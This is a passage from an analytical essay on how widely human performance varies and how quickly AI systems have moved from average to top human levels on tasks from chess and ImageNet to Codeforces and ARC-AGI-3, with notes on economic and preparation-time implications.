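He proposed several explanations for this, of which the best known is a model with eight hurdles. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, use criticism well, submit the paper and make the changes the journal wants. If the chances of clearing the hurdles are independent, the rate of publication is proportional to their product:

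*N* ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so a product of many independent factors tends towards a log-normal distribution. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight steps will publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as many papers. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of *The Science of Science*, gives a simpler case, in which somebody twice as good at three of the steps and equal at the others will publish eight times as much.

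In the model, modest differences in skill could produce Shockley's result, but other processes could too. Readers of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post about the paper, suggested that early success brings money and collaborators, which bring more success. Paper counts are also a crude measure of achievement. *Productivity of a Scientist* notes that laboratory technicians in some fields have their names on more than a hundred papers but rarely get credit for the ideas.

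Differences in more ordinary jobs are much smaller. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) gathered data on how much employees produced. It corrected for measurement error, which exaggerates differences, and for the limited range of people who hold a given job, which makes them look smaller. The standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in complex ones. Differences in sales jobs were considerably larger.

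If output follows a bell curve, a worker two standard deviations above the average would therefore produce 1.4 times the average in a simple job and almost twice the average in a complex one. But output in complex jobs cannot follow a bell curve exactly, because a worker three standard deviations below the average would then have negative output.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme cases are much more common than on a bell curve. The standard example is a power law, which Alfred Lotka reported for scientists' publication counts in 1926. He counted the papers of 6,891 chemistry authors and found that the number of authors with *N* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*N*². For every 100 authors with a single paper, there would be about 25 with two and one with ten.

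In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued that most individual performance follows a power law. They tested whether a bell curve or a power law better fitted each of 198 samples, which covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The power law fitted better in 186 of them. They left out supervisors' performance ratings because employers often tell supervisors to make their ratings follow a bell curve.

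The largest of their studies counted articles by 490,185 researchers in the top five journals of 54 fields between 2000 and mid-2009. In agriculture, about 35 authors would have had ten or more articles if output had followed a bell curve, but 460 did. Across all fields, the top 1% of authors produced 10% of the output and the top 5% produced 26%. About two thirds of authors were below the average of 1.9 articles, so the median author had one. An author at the 99.86th percentile, which is three standard deviations above the median on a bell curve, had 26. That is a ratio of 26 to 1, compared with at most 3.81 to 1 for the traits in Wechsler's list.

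The other studies gave similar results. Of 3,313 people with Grammy nominations, 64 had more than ten, whereas a bell curve predicted five. The power law did worst with politicians, whose performance was measured by repeated election or length of service, but it still fitted 31 of 42 samples better than a bell curve did.

James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in 2014 with *On the Distribution of Job Performance*. They suggested that the extreme results came from how O'Boyle and Aguinis had measured performance, and listed seven conditions a measure must meet to reveal the distribution. For example, it must reflect behaviour and combine many behaviours. A Grammy nomination does not easily meet the first condition, because it records what voters did.

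According to Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, their key demonstration concerned samples taken only from the upper tail of a bell curve. If researchers study only people more than two standard deviations above the average, about 73% of those people will be within half a standard deviation of the cut-off, and only 6% will be more than a full standard deviation above it. The sample will look like a crowd of ordinary performers and a few stars, even though the whole population follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis's samples have this problem because they leave out people with no articles in a leading journal, or no Grammy nominations.

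Selection probably doesn't explain everything. In the same example, someone at the 99.86th percentile of the selected group is only about seven times as far above the cut-off as the group's median member, well short of 26 to 1. But a poor fit to the bell curve does not establish a power law. *Productivity of a Scientist* says that telling a power law from a log-normal distribution often takes a lot of data, and O'Boyle and Aguinis did not compare those two.

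In later work, the result depends on the job and the measure. Chambers (2016) found that managers' ratings fit a bell curve best, while several other indicators followed an exponential distribution, which has more extreme cases than a bell curve but fewer than a power law. The same year, a team that included Aguinis and Harry Joo published an analysis of 229 datasets, using a finer method to identify the shape of each distribution. Power laws were more likely in complex jobs and those with more autonomy. The team interpreted this as cumulative advantage, in which being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. If that is right, differences in output overstate differences in ability, at least in those jobs.

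In *How much does performance differ between people* (2021), Max Daniel and Todd collected some of the most lopsided cases. The top 0.5% of start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator accounted for more than two thirds of the total market value. The top 1% of bestselling authors stayed on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median one. In *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), 80,000 Hours' summary of the research, Todd wrote that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in a field like scientific research could multiply a person's expected output several times. Start-up values and book sales also depend heavily on luck and other people's choices, so they are weak evidence about ability.

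Most of these studies compare people within one occupation. The median adult has published no scientific papers, so the ratio of a top scientist's output to the median adult's is undefined. If AGI means matching the median person, the relevant gap between average and top performance in specialised work is larger than any these studies report.

### What a chess rating means

Chess has an unusually precise scale. The Elo system gives every player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and a player's expected score is the average number of points per game. For a player whose rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's, it is:

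*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

With a 400-point rating lead, *E* is 1/1.1, or 0.91, so the stronger player scores about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Each further 400 rating points multiplies this ratio by ten.

AI Impacts puts the human range at Elo ratings of about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and calls this conservative. The gap of 2,000 rating points is five steps of 400, each of which multiplies the odds by ten, so the odds are 10⁵ to 1 in the champion's favor. The champion's expected score is 0.99999 per game, and the beginner can expect about one point in 100,000 games. A player rated 1,800, halfway between them, would score about one point in 317 games against the champion and concede about one point in 317 games to the beginner.

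Nobody has played 100,000 such games. The figure comes from chaining together results between players closer in strength, and it may be inaccurate for gaps this large. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so a player rated 2,800 is not "3.5 times as good" as one rated 800. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change that ratio but leave every prediction the same.

### The answer depends on the unit

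Wechsler's ratio for IQ means little, because no IQ score marks a complete absence of intelligence as zero metres marks an absence of height. Ratios of body temperature have the same weakness. If one person's body is at 36 °C and another's is at 38 °C, the ratio is 1.06 in Celsius, 1.04 in Fahrenheit and 1.006 in kelvins.

Even measures with a true zero can give different sizes for the same gap. If two bookkeepers work at the same speed, but one gets 99% of entries right and the other 99.9%, the second gets only about 0.9% more entries right but makes one-tenth as many errors.

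| Measure | First bookkeeper | Second bookkeeper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 |
| Correct entries | 99% | 99.9% | 1.01 |
| Errors per 1,000 entries | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of completing 500 entries without an error | 0.7% | 61% | About 92 |

All four ratios are correct. An employer who can easily fix mistakes will hardly care which bookkeeper gets the job, but an employer who needs 500 perfect entries in a row can realistically hire only one of them.

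The published measurements differ in the same way, though they also compare different people.

| Measure | People compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the 2016 Olympic 100-metre final | Winner and runner-up | 1.01 |
| Card sorting (Wechsler) | Near the top and near the bottom of 1,000 people | 2.5 |
| Output in complex jobs (Hunter and colleagues) | Two SDs above average and the average | About 2 |
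| Articles in leading journals (O'Boyle and Aguinis) | 99.86th percentile and median author | 26 |
| Rate of publication (Shockley) | Some researchers and others | At least 50 |
| Expected points at chess (Elo formula) | World champion and beginner | About 100,000 |

The ratio between top and average performance is small for times and simple physical tasks. It is larger for counts of successes, especially when success requires many things to go right or when the winner takes nearly everything. *Productivity of a Scientist* gives the example of the 2016 Olympic 100-metre final, which Usain Bolt won in 9.81 seconds, with Justin Gatlin second in 9.89. Their times differed by less than 1%, but only Bolt won a gold medal.

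People often explain great achievements by saying either that geniuses have only slightly more ability than their colleagues but small differences in ability have enormous effects, or that geniuses have vastly more ability and achieve in proportion to it. These can be the same theory with ability measured in different units.

Suppose a scale gives a chimpanzee 0 points, an average person 10 and Einstein 17, and that scientific output doubles with every point. In points, Einstein is closer to the average person than the average person is to the chimpanzee. If we instead measure ability by the output itself, the chimpanzee has 1 unit, the average person 1,024 and Einstein 131,072. On a diagram drawn to this second scale, the chimpanzee and the average person almost coincide, and Einstein is far to the right, where Hofstadter thought he belonged. Both scales lead to the same predictions about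 who will discover what, so counting discoveries can't show that one of them is correct.

Output might rise so steeply with ability in theoretical physics because the open problems are the ones that ordinary physicists have already failed to solve. Somebody slightly better may therefore be able to solve several that nobody else can. In carrying water, by contrast, a person who can carry twice as much needs half as many trips, and a weak person still contributes something.

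Yudkowsky's scale measures distance between brain designs, and most of the studies measure output, so they can both be right. The dispute still has substance because people use his diagram to predict how much work AI developers will need to get from average to top human performance, which AI Impacts says is the distance it cares about most. That work can be measured in years, money or computing power, but it can't be worked out from anatomy or paper counts.

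### Training and innate ability

Matthew Barnett, in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019), argued that both sides had confused competence with the ability to learn. He took the distinction from the researcher Eric Drexler, who observed that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well.

Barnett expected Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion, to beat him easily even blindfolded. But Carlsen had played for several hours a day since he was five, and Barnett had hardly played at all. It would be fairer to compare Carlsen with people who had practised as much as he had, and Barnett expected the differences among them to be much smaller. He offered two versions of his claim. One is that people with equal background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. The other is that most people could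 learn whatever the best people can, if they really tried, whereas a mouse could never learn chess.

Barnett's other explanation, for the differences that remain, is Grace's point about harmful mutations applied to learning. If you break a random part in each of 100 identical machines, some will stop, some will slow down and some will carry on as before. Barnett thought that people who cannot learn calculus despite great effort have a "broken part", which might be as small as a tendency to drift off during lectures. Nobody is free of such faults, so even people near the top vary.

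The post contains no experiment that tests the claim about equal learning rates, and the evidence on training is mixed. The Hungarian teacher László Polgár trained his three daughters from early childhood to become chess champions. Two became grandmasters and the third became an international master, which is one title lower. Their success suggests that ordinary players are far below what they could have reached. But the sisters still differed considerably in ability, and one of them, Judit, was for a time among the ten best players in the world. They also shared their parents' genes, so their success cannot show what most children would achieve with the same training.

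Schools may also widen the differences between students. According to a 2025 article in Quillette, an opinion magazine, a good curriculum and experienced teachers have this effect because weaker students improve slightly and the most able improve more. We would expect this if people learn at even modestly different rates. A student who learns 20% faster than a classmate is 20 facts ahead when the classmate has learned 100, and 200 ahead when the classmate has learned 1,000. The gap in facts has grown tenfold, although the ratio between the students is still 1.2.

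Barnett's distinction also matters when comparing machines with humans. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, needed about a hundred million games to reach his level, according to Barnett, while Lee had played about 50,000. AlphaGo's competence was slightly above the top of the human range, but it learned about 2,000 times more slowly than Lee, measured by number of games.

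## How quickly has AI gone from average to top human performance?

Another way to measure the range of human performance is by how long AI takes to cross it. The crossing time for a task is the time between the first AI to reach some lower human standard and the first to reach a higher one. AI took decades to cross the range in chess and Go. Since 2023, it has taken months on some tests, although few of those tests have scores for average people, and even fewer have scores for the best people.

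### Games, photographs and eye scans

Between 2018 and 2020, AI Impacts worked out when AI reached each end of the range of human performance on several tasks. For games, it counted from when a program first played like a human beginner. A beginner plays worse than the average regular player but probably about as well as the median adult, who hardly plays chess or Go.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets beginner level at an Elo rating of 800. According to Hans Moravec, who gave no source, a program played at that level in 1957. Programs passed the top human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 and Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human, had 2,851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov nine years earlier, but one match does not prove that it was the stronger player. Going from beginner to top human level took about 49 years, at an average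 of 43 rating points a year. At that pace, going from an average player's rating of 1,500 to Kasparov's would take a little over 30 years.

The dates for Go are vaguer. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987, because programs rarely entered human tournaments then and so had no ratings. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, so by that estimate AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range. Progress was much faster at the end. Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, noted that no program had beaten a professional in an even game as late as September 2015, and that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016.

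For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* estimates that the crossing took about 38 years. It ended with the 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Unusually, that estimate starts from a better-than-average player, but the evidence for the starting point is thin because developers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs.

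AI never quite reached top human performance in the video game StarCraft. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) counted about 21 years from the game's release in 1998 to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship standings. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human, and in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) mostly agreed. DeepMind then limited AlphaStar's speed. The slower version outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, but the remaining 0.2% includes all the champions.

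AI went from average to top human performance by far the fastest on ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its estimate of untrained human performance on five people, the researchers and some of their friends, whose median error rate was 19%. The program AlexNet beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. The estimate for trained humans comes from one annotator, who had practised on a few hundred images and had an error rate of 5.1%. A program beat that in 2015.

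Both baselines are weak, because five friends are not a random sample and there are no competitions for people in labeling photographs. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as average human performance. It dates the crossing from average to superhuman performance to 2015–2017, while AI Impacts' crossing ends in 2015.

Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson compared programs only with ophthalmologists, who on average detected 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. A 1996 program detected 88.4% of cases and cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes, and a Google program reached 97.5% and 93.4% in 2016. Johnson describes this progress as taking about ten years, but the dates are 20 years apart.

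| Task | Lower standard | Higher standard | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Highest-rated human, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Roughly level with the champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Top-ranked human, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional level, 2018 | About 21 |
| Limit hold 'em | Above-average player, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
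| Retinopathy | Just below ophthalmologists, 1996 | Level with ophthalmologists, 2016 | 20 |
| ImageNet | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | One trained annotator, 2015 | 3 |

### Crossings since 2023

Each of those programs did a single task. Most of the recent advances from average to top human performance have come from general-purpose language models, and programming contests provide one of the clearest examples. The website Codeforces rates human competitors on a scale much like Elo. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave the model a rating of 392 in March 2023, which put it in the bottom 5% of competitors. According to the company's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1-preview, from September 2024, had a rating of 1,258, higher than 62% of competitors. Its successor o3, announced that December, had a rating of 2,724, higher than 99.8%.

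In competitive programming, AI went from slightly above the median competitor to the top 0.2% in about three months. The median competitor is already far above the median adult, who cannot program. The best humans were still well ahead at that point, with ratings above 3,500. But in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals for university teams, while the best human team solved 11.

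The International Mathematical Olympiad tests only the top end of the range of human ability, because each country sends up to six of its best school students. An average adult would probably score close to zero, so an AI passes the average almost as soon as it can solve any of the problems. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in July 2024, one point short of a gold medal. A year later, its Gemini Deep Think model scored 35 and earned gold, while five students got full marks. Business Data Solutions' *AI Benchmarks* lists the model's result among the year's milestones.

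FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems, has the same limitation. The best models solved under 2% of it in November 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part, for a model the company released in September 2026. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives a human baseline of 35%, the share of problems that about 40 exceptional undergraduates and specialists solved together, working in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. That baseline doesn't measure how an average person would score or how much the best mathematician could solve in a month.

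Forecasting has baselines for both average and top human performance. In ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and models estimate the probabilities of future events. Each receives a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The scores are adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. In October 2025 the institute reported that the leading models had passed the median member of the public. The best model scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Extrapolating from the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

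### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation tested each game on ten members of the public before including it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that humans can solve all of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten finished each one, and a typical person may not finish them all.

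The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the median tester who completed a level took *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is:

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the median finisher scores 25%, and one that never finishes scores zero. Later levels count for more. A cap limits the credit for beating the human baseline, and no game can contribute more than 100%.

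Suppose three people complete a level in 10, 20 and 40 actions. The baseline is the median, 20 actions, so the slowest person scores 25%. The fastest person used half as many actions as the median person but scores only a little more. A total of 100% is therefore better than the average tester would get, but it may be far from the best performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%, based on records of people playing the public games.

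| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Mid-year | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models the foundation tested in March. ARC Prize published the mid-year score in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

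The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In July, the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's setup kept the reasoning and summarised long records, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize prefers a minimal setup that is the same for every company, and thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But people playing these games don't forget their plans after each move, so OpenAI's setup seems closer to the conditions the human testers had. Scores from different setups should not be mixed, so the gain for OpenAI's models between July and September was from 7.8% to 62.7% on the standard setup, not to 99.9%.

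Some of the early failure may have come from how the games present information. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games as closely as it could, using short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of these text versions, though it had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) likewise argues that the scores depend on perception rather than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* disputes this. Software that researchers had built for such games raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1% without changing how the model received the grid. On another game, the same software left its score at 0%.

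GPT-6 Astra did surpass the human average. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup, compared with an estimated 48% for people, and it played private games that are harder than the public ones used for that estimate. On the adapted setup, at one effort setting, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished them, and about half as many on average. However, ARC Prize did not compare it with the fastest person on each level, so nobody has shown whether or when it passed the best human.

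| Test | AI's progress | Human baseline | Did anyone measure average to top? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | 62nd to 99.8th percentile, September to December 2024 | Contest programmers | Yes, but not as far as the best |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 28 to 35 points out of 42, July 2024 to July 2025 | Top school students | No, only the top end |
| FrontierMath | Under 2% to 98% (Tier 4), November 2024 to September 2026 | Combined score of several strong teams | No |
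| ForecastBench | Past the public, behind superforecasters in October 2025 | The public and superforecasters | Yes, but the crossing was incomplete |
| ARC-AGI-3 (adapted setup) | 38.3% to 99.9%, July to September 2026 | Members of the public | The average, but not the top |

### Have crossings become faster?

A list of tasks on which AI has gone from average to top human performance since 2023 can only include fast cases. If AI reached average performance on a task in 2023 and top performance by the end of 2026, it took less than four years, and slower cases are still in progress. The list of older games goes back to the 1950s, so it can include slow cases too.

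The choice of tasks adds to this effect. Test designers who want to show what AI still cannot do pick tasks that people find easy and current models fail. Developers then work on those tasks, and researchers lose interest once models reach the maximum score. A reader of Alexander's post suggested a different kind of selection, in which people only stage contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning, so nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets. AI Impacts' list is also selective, as it is mostly board games, and AI Impacts warned that slow crossings might be less common elsewhere.

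Percentage scores also make the top of the range look closer than it is, because they stop at 100%. Chess ratings have no maximum, and the best program's rating rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in 2020, all of it above the human range. If chess programs had taken a test that only measured skill up to the level of a good club player, they would have reached the maximum score decades before they beat Kasparov.

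Even so, the Codeforces ratings are strong evidence that AI has gone from average to top human performance much faster in at least one field than it did in the older cases. The rating scale has no upper limit, and thousands of people are rated on it. OpenAI's models gained over 2,300 points in 21 months, while chess programs took 49 years to gain 2,100. A point isn't worth exactly the same on both scales, but the difference in speed is far too large for that to matter.

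Progress looks more gradual when many tests are combined. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models on a single scale of capability and finds that the leading ones improve by about 0.6 units a year. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the scale, treating each group as another model and using only technical and scientific tests. Average humans scored 0.55, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53.

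On the lab's trend line, AI passed the average human in December 2022 and the domain expert in May 2025, and it will pass the top performer in about October 2027. The steps from average to expert and from expert to top are the same size and take 29 months each, so going from average to top takes nearly five years. At Epoch AI's rate of 0.6 units a year, it would take between six and seven years.

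Little human data supports these dates. The top-performer level depends on two scores, one from a three-time olympiad gold medallist on hard competition problems and one from a top player at working out where photographs were taken. A reader objected that AI could not have passed the average human, because the average human still has a job. The lab replied that its results measure accuracy on closed-ended test questions, not the ability to replace workers.

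The lab later divided the scale into four skills, because some puzzles are easy for people but hard for models, and others are the reverse. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, every model since 2023 scores above every human group on scientific knowledge, so the data don't show when models passed each group. On abstract puzzles, the best models of August 2026 had probably passed the average human, and if the trend continued, models would pass domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. But in four of the ten runs of the statistical model, the best models were still below the average human. Scores were available for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test.

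The lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* is the most direct test of whether the pace of progress has changed. It scores 21 language models on scales based on how demanding a question is, so adding new models does not change the old scores. Progress was close to linear on nearly every scale, with no sign of speeding up. On one scale, each step represents roughly ten times as much human working time, so linear progress there means exponential growth in the length of the tasks. The paper compares models with 13-to-14-year-olds, not adults. Models overtook good students of that age between mid-2023 and mid-2024, but this does not show how long AI takes to go from average adult to expert performance.

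AI probably now goes from average to top human performance faster than it used to on text-based problems whose answers a computer can check. For cognitive work as a whole, the best estimate is that this takes several years, but that estimate is based on very few human scores.

### Tasks where AI has stayed inside the range

The retinopathy programs performed slightly worse than experts for 20 years. A 2013 system detected 97% of cases but correctly cleared only 59% of healthy eyes, and a 2016 system detected 94% and cleared 72%. Developers could raise one number by lowering the other, but no program matched ophthalmologists on both until late 2016.

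Self-driving cars were in a similar position in 2017, when Alexander wrote that progress had stalled at a level better than the worst human drivers and worse than the best. He thought the cars were far better than people at judging distances and reacting quickly, but much worse at handling ice or animals on the road. A machine with such uneven skills can stay within the human range on average for years, even though it does not drive like any human. He was puzzled that the average so often fell within that range, rather than far above or below it.

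Office work is a current example. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, according to its *Our latest work*. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two most capable models on its index. That is a professional standard, and the models may well do better than a median adult would in the same job.

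On some tasks, AI still performs below the average human. Most adults can read an analogue clock almost without thinking, but *AI Benchmarks* reports that the best model in the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, read them correctly 50.1% of the time.

### Time to learn from weaker systems

How long AI takes to go from average to top human performance matters partly because it affects how long people will have to prepare for superintelligence. If the change were slow, companies would widely use AI that works about as well as an ordinary employee, because it would be very valuable. People would see how it goes wrong while a competent person could still notice and correct its mistakes, and they could improve safety methods and laws before any AI outdid every expert. Alexander imagined a much faster change, with AI reaching the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's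 level the next day. He thought this would be disorienting, and dangerous if the AI's goals were badly aligned with ours.

AI has not gone from average to top human performance nearly that fast in any recorded case. The fastest case took two or three months, which is still too short for a government to study a problem and pass a law. The lab's figure for technical questions is five years, which would be enough time for several generations of models and some legislation.

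However, the argument depends on AI becoming useful at about the level of an average person, and in skilled work it often becomes useful later. Programs that detect retinopathy were worth using only once they were roughly as good as ophthalmologists, so doctors gained no experience of relying on them while they improved through most of the human range. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* dates the first US regulatory clearance to 2018, two years after Google's result. In a later study in Thailand, the screening system rejected between 8% and 39% of images as too poor to use, partly because of bad lighting. Problems like this only show up in real clinics, and there is little time to find them when a program passes through the human range in three years.

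Cost can also delay the use of an AI long after it has passed the average person in skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

There is also a difficulty in going from single tasks to general systems. Suppose that AI counts as AGI once it has reached the average on every task, and as superintelligence once it has passed the best human on every task. The time between them is:

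gap = (date it passes the best human on the last task) − (date it reaches the average on the last task)

The last task on which AI reaches the average may not be the last on which it passes the best human. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI reaches the average at programming in 2024 and passes the best programmer in 2027, but reaches the average at managing staff only in 2030 and passes the best manager in 2031. The gap between reaching the average at both tasks and passing the best human at both is one year, although programming alone took three. The gap is always at least the crossing time of the last task on which AI reaches the average, and at most the crossing time of the last task on which it passes the best human. It therefore depends on the tasks that are hardest for AI, and nobody has a crossing time for those yet.

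In this example, people have six years before AGI to learn from AI that can program but manages staff badly, which is much longer than the one-year gap suggests. But for the last three of those years, no human programmer is good enough to check the AI's best code, so some of the danger people were preparing for arrives before AGI does.

The example also treats the two tasks as independent, but AI that programs better than anyone could speed up AI research and so shorten the time AI takes to go from average to top human performance at managing staff. AI Impacts similarly wrote that its figures for past tasks would be less informative if future progress came from AI improving itself.

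## What changes when AI moves from average to top human ability?

An AI that does a job as well as the average person may keep improving until it matches the top performers. In some jobs that improvement would only make the work a little cheaper, but in others it would determine whether anyone succeeds at all. "Average" here means the median person who does the work, not the median adult, and "top" means the few best specialists.

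### Why mediocre performers don't add up to a great one

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why a few performers earn far more than rivals who seem almost as good. Part of his answer, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* summarises it, is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. Several mediocre concerts are not equivalent to one outstanding concert. For the same reason, Rosen suggested that a surgeon who is 10% more successful than others could probably charge more than 10% extra, since a patient can't make up the difference by having two operations.

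The other part is the size of the audience. A singer puts the same effort into a recording whether a thousand or ten million people buy it. If listeners prefer the better singer even slightly, and her recordings can reach all of them, she can take most of the market.

A great surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, which leaves plenty of work for other surgeons. But a company that has trained one excellent AI can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Excellent work is scarce today because few people can do it. AI at the top of the human range would remove much of that scarcity, while AI at the average level would only add to the supply of average work.

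Rosen's account has a rival, at least in the arts. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) says that economists disagree about how talent and success are related. In Adler's own theory, people enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can discuss it with others who know it. Audiences therefore gather around a few names, and luck can decide which ones. If he is right, stars' incomes reveal little about how much top ability is worth. His theory applies less well where people can test the result, such as whether a patient survives or a bridge stands.

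### Work that adds up and work where the best attempt counts

The number of claims an insurer processes is the sum of what each clerk handles, so two average clerks can replace a brilliant one who works twice as fast. An AI that matches the average clerk can take over nearly all of this work. Improving the AI further saves money, but the insurer could process just as many claims by running more copies.

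Finding a proof is different, because 999 failed attempts and one success are as good as 1,000 successes. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. With 1,000 attempts and a 0.1% chance each, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. About 4,600 attempts would raise this to 99%. Many weak attempts can therefore replace a strong one, provided each has a realistic chance of success. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is only about 0.1%. For an average mathematician facing a famous open problem, the chance per attempt may be lower still.

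The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one AI share the same training, so if one copy fails on a problem, the others may all fail too. In every row of the table below, an attempt on a randomly chosen problem has a 0.1% chance of success. The rows differ in how many problems fall into the copies' shared blind spot.

| Problems in the shared blind spot | Chance per attempt on the other problems | Chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds |
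|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 63% |
| Half | 0.2% | 43% |
| 99% | 10% | 1% |

In the last row, a million more copies would not help, because the first 1,000 already solve practically every problem that any number of copies could. A better mind could help, and so could an equally able one that fails on different problems. Companies might therefore get more from running several different models than from running more copies of one.

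Somebody also has to find the success among the failures. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If one of the 1,000 attempts is correct, the reviewer will accept it along with about ten wrong ones. In mathematics, software can avoid this problem by checking a formal proof line by line. No such software exists for business strategies or theories of history, so average attempts in those areas are useful only to someone with very good judgement.

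Many jobs mix the two kinds of work. Several ordinary lawyers can divide the research for a case, but only one can address the court at a time.

### Does research depend on a few top scientists?

Some scientists publish far more than others, but this doesn't settle whether the less productive ones are necessary to science. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought that science advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested this idea by looking at whom physicists cited. Even physicists whose own papers drew little notice mostly cited a small group of eminent colleagues, so the Coles concluded that a few scientists produce most of the progress. But citations are an imperfect guide, because scientists rarely cite the people who built the instruments or cleaned the data.

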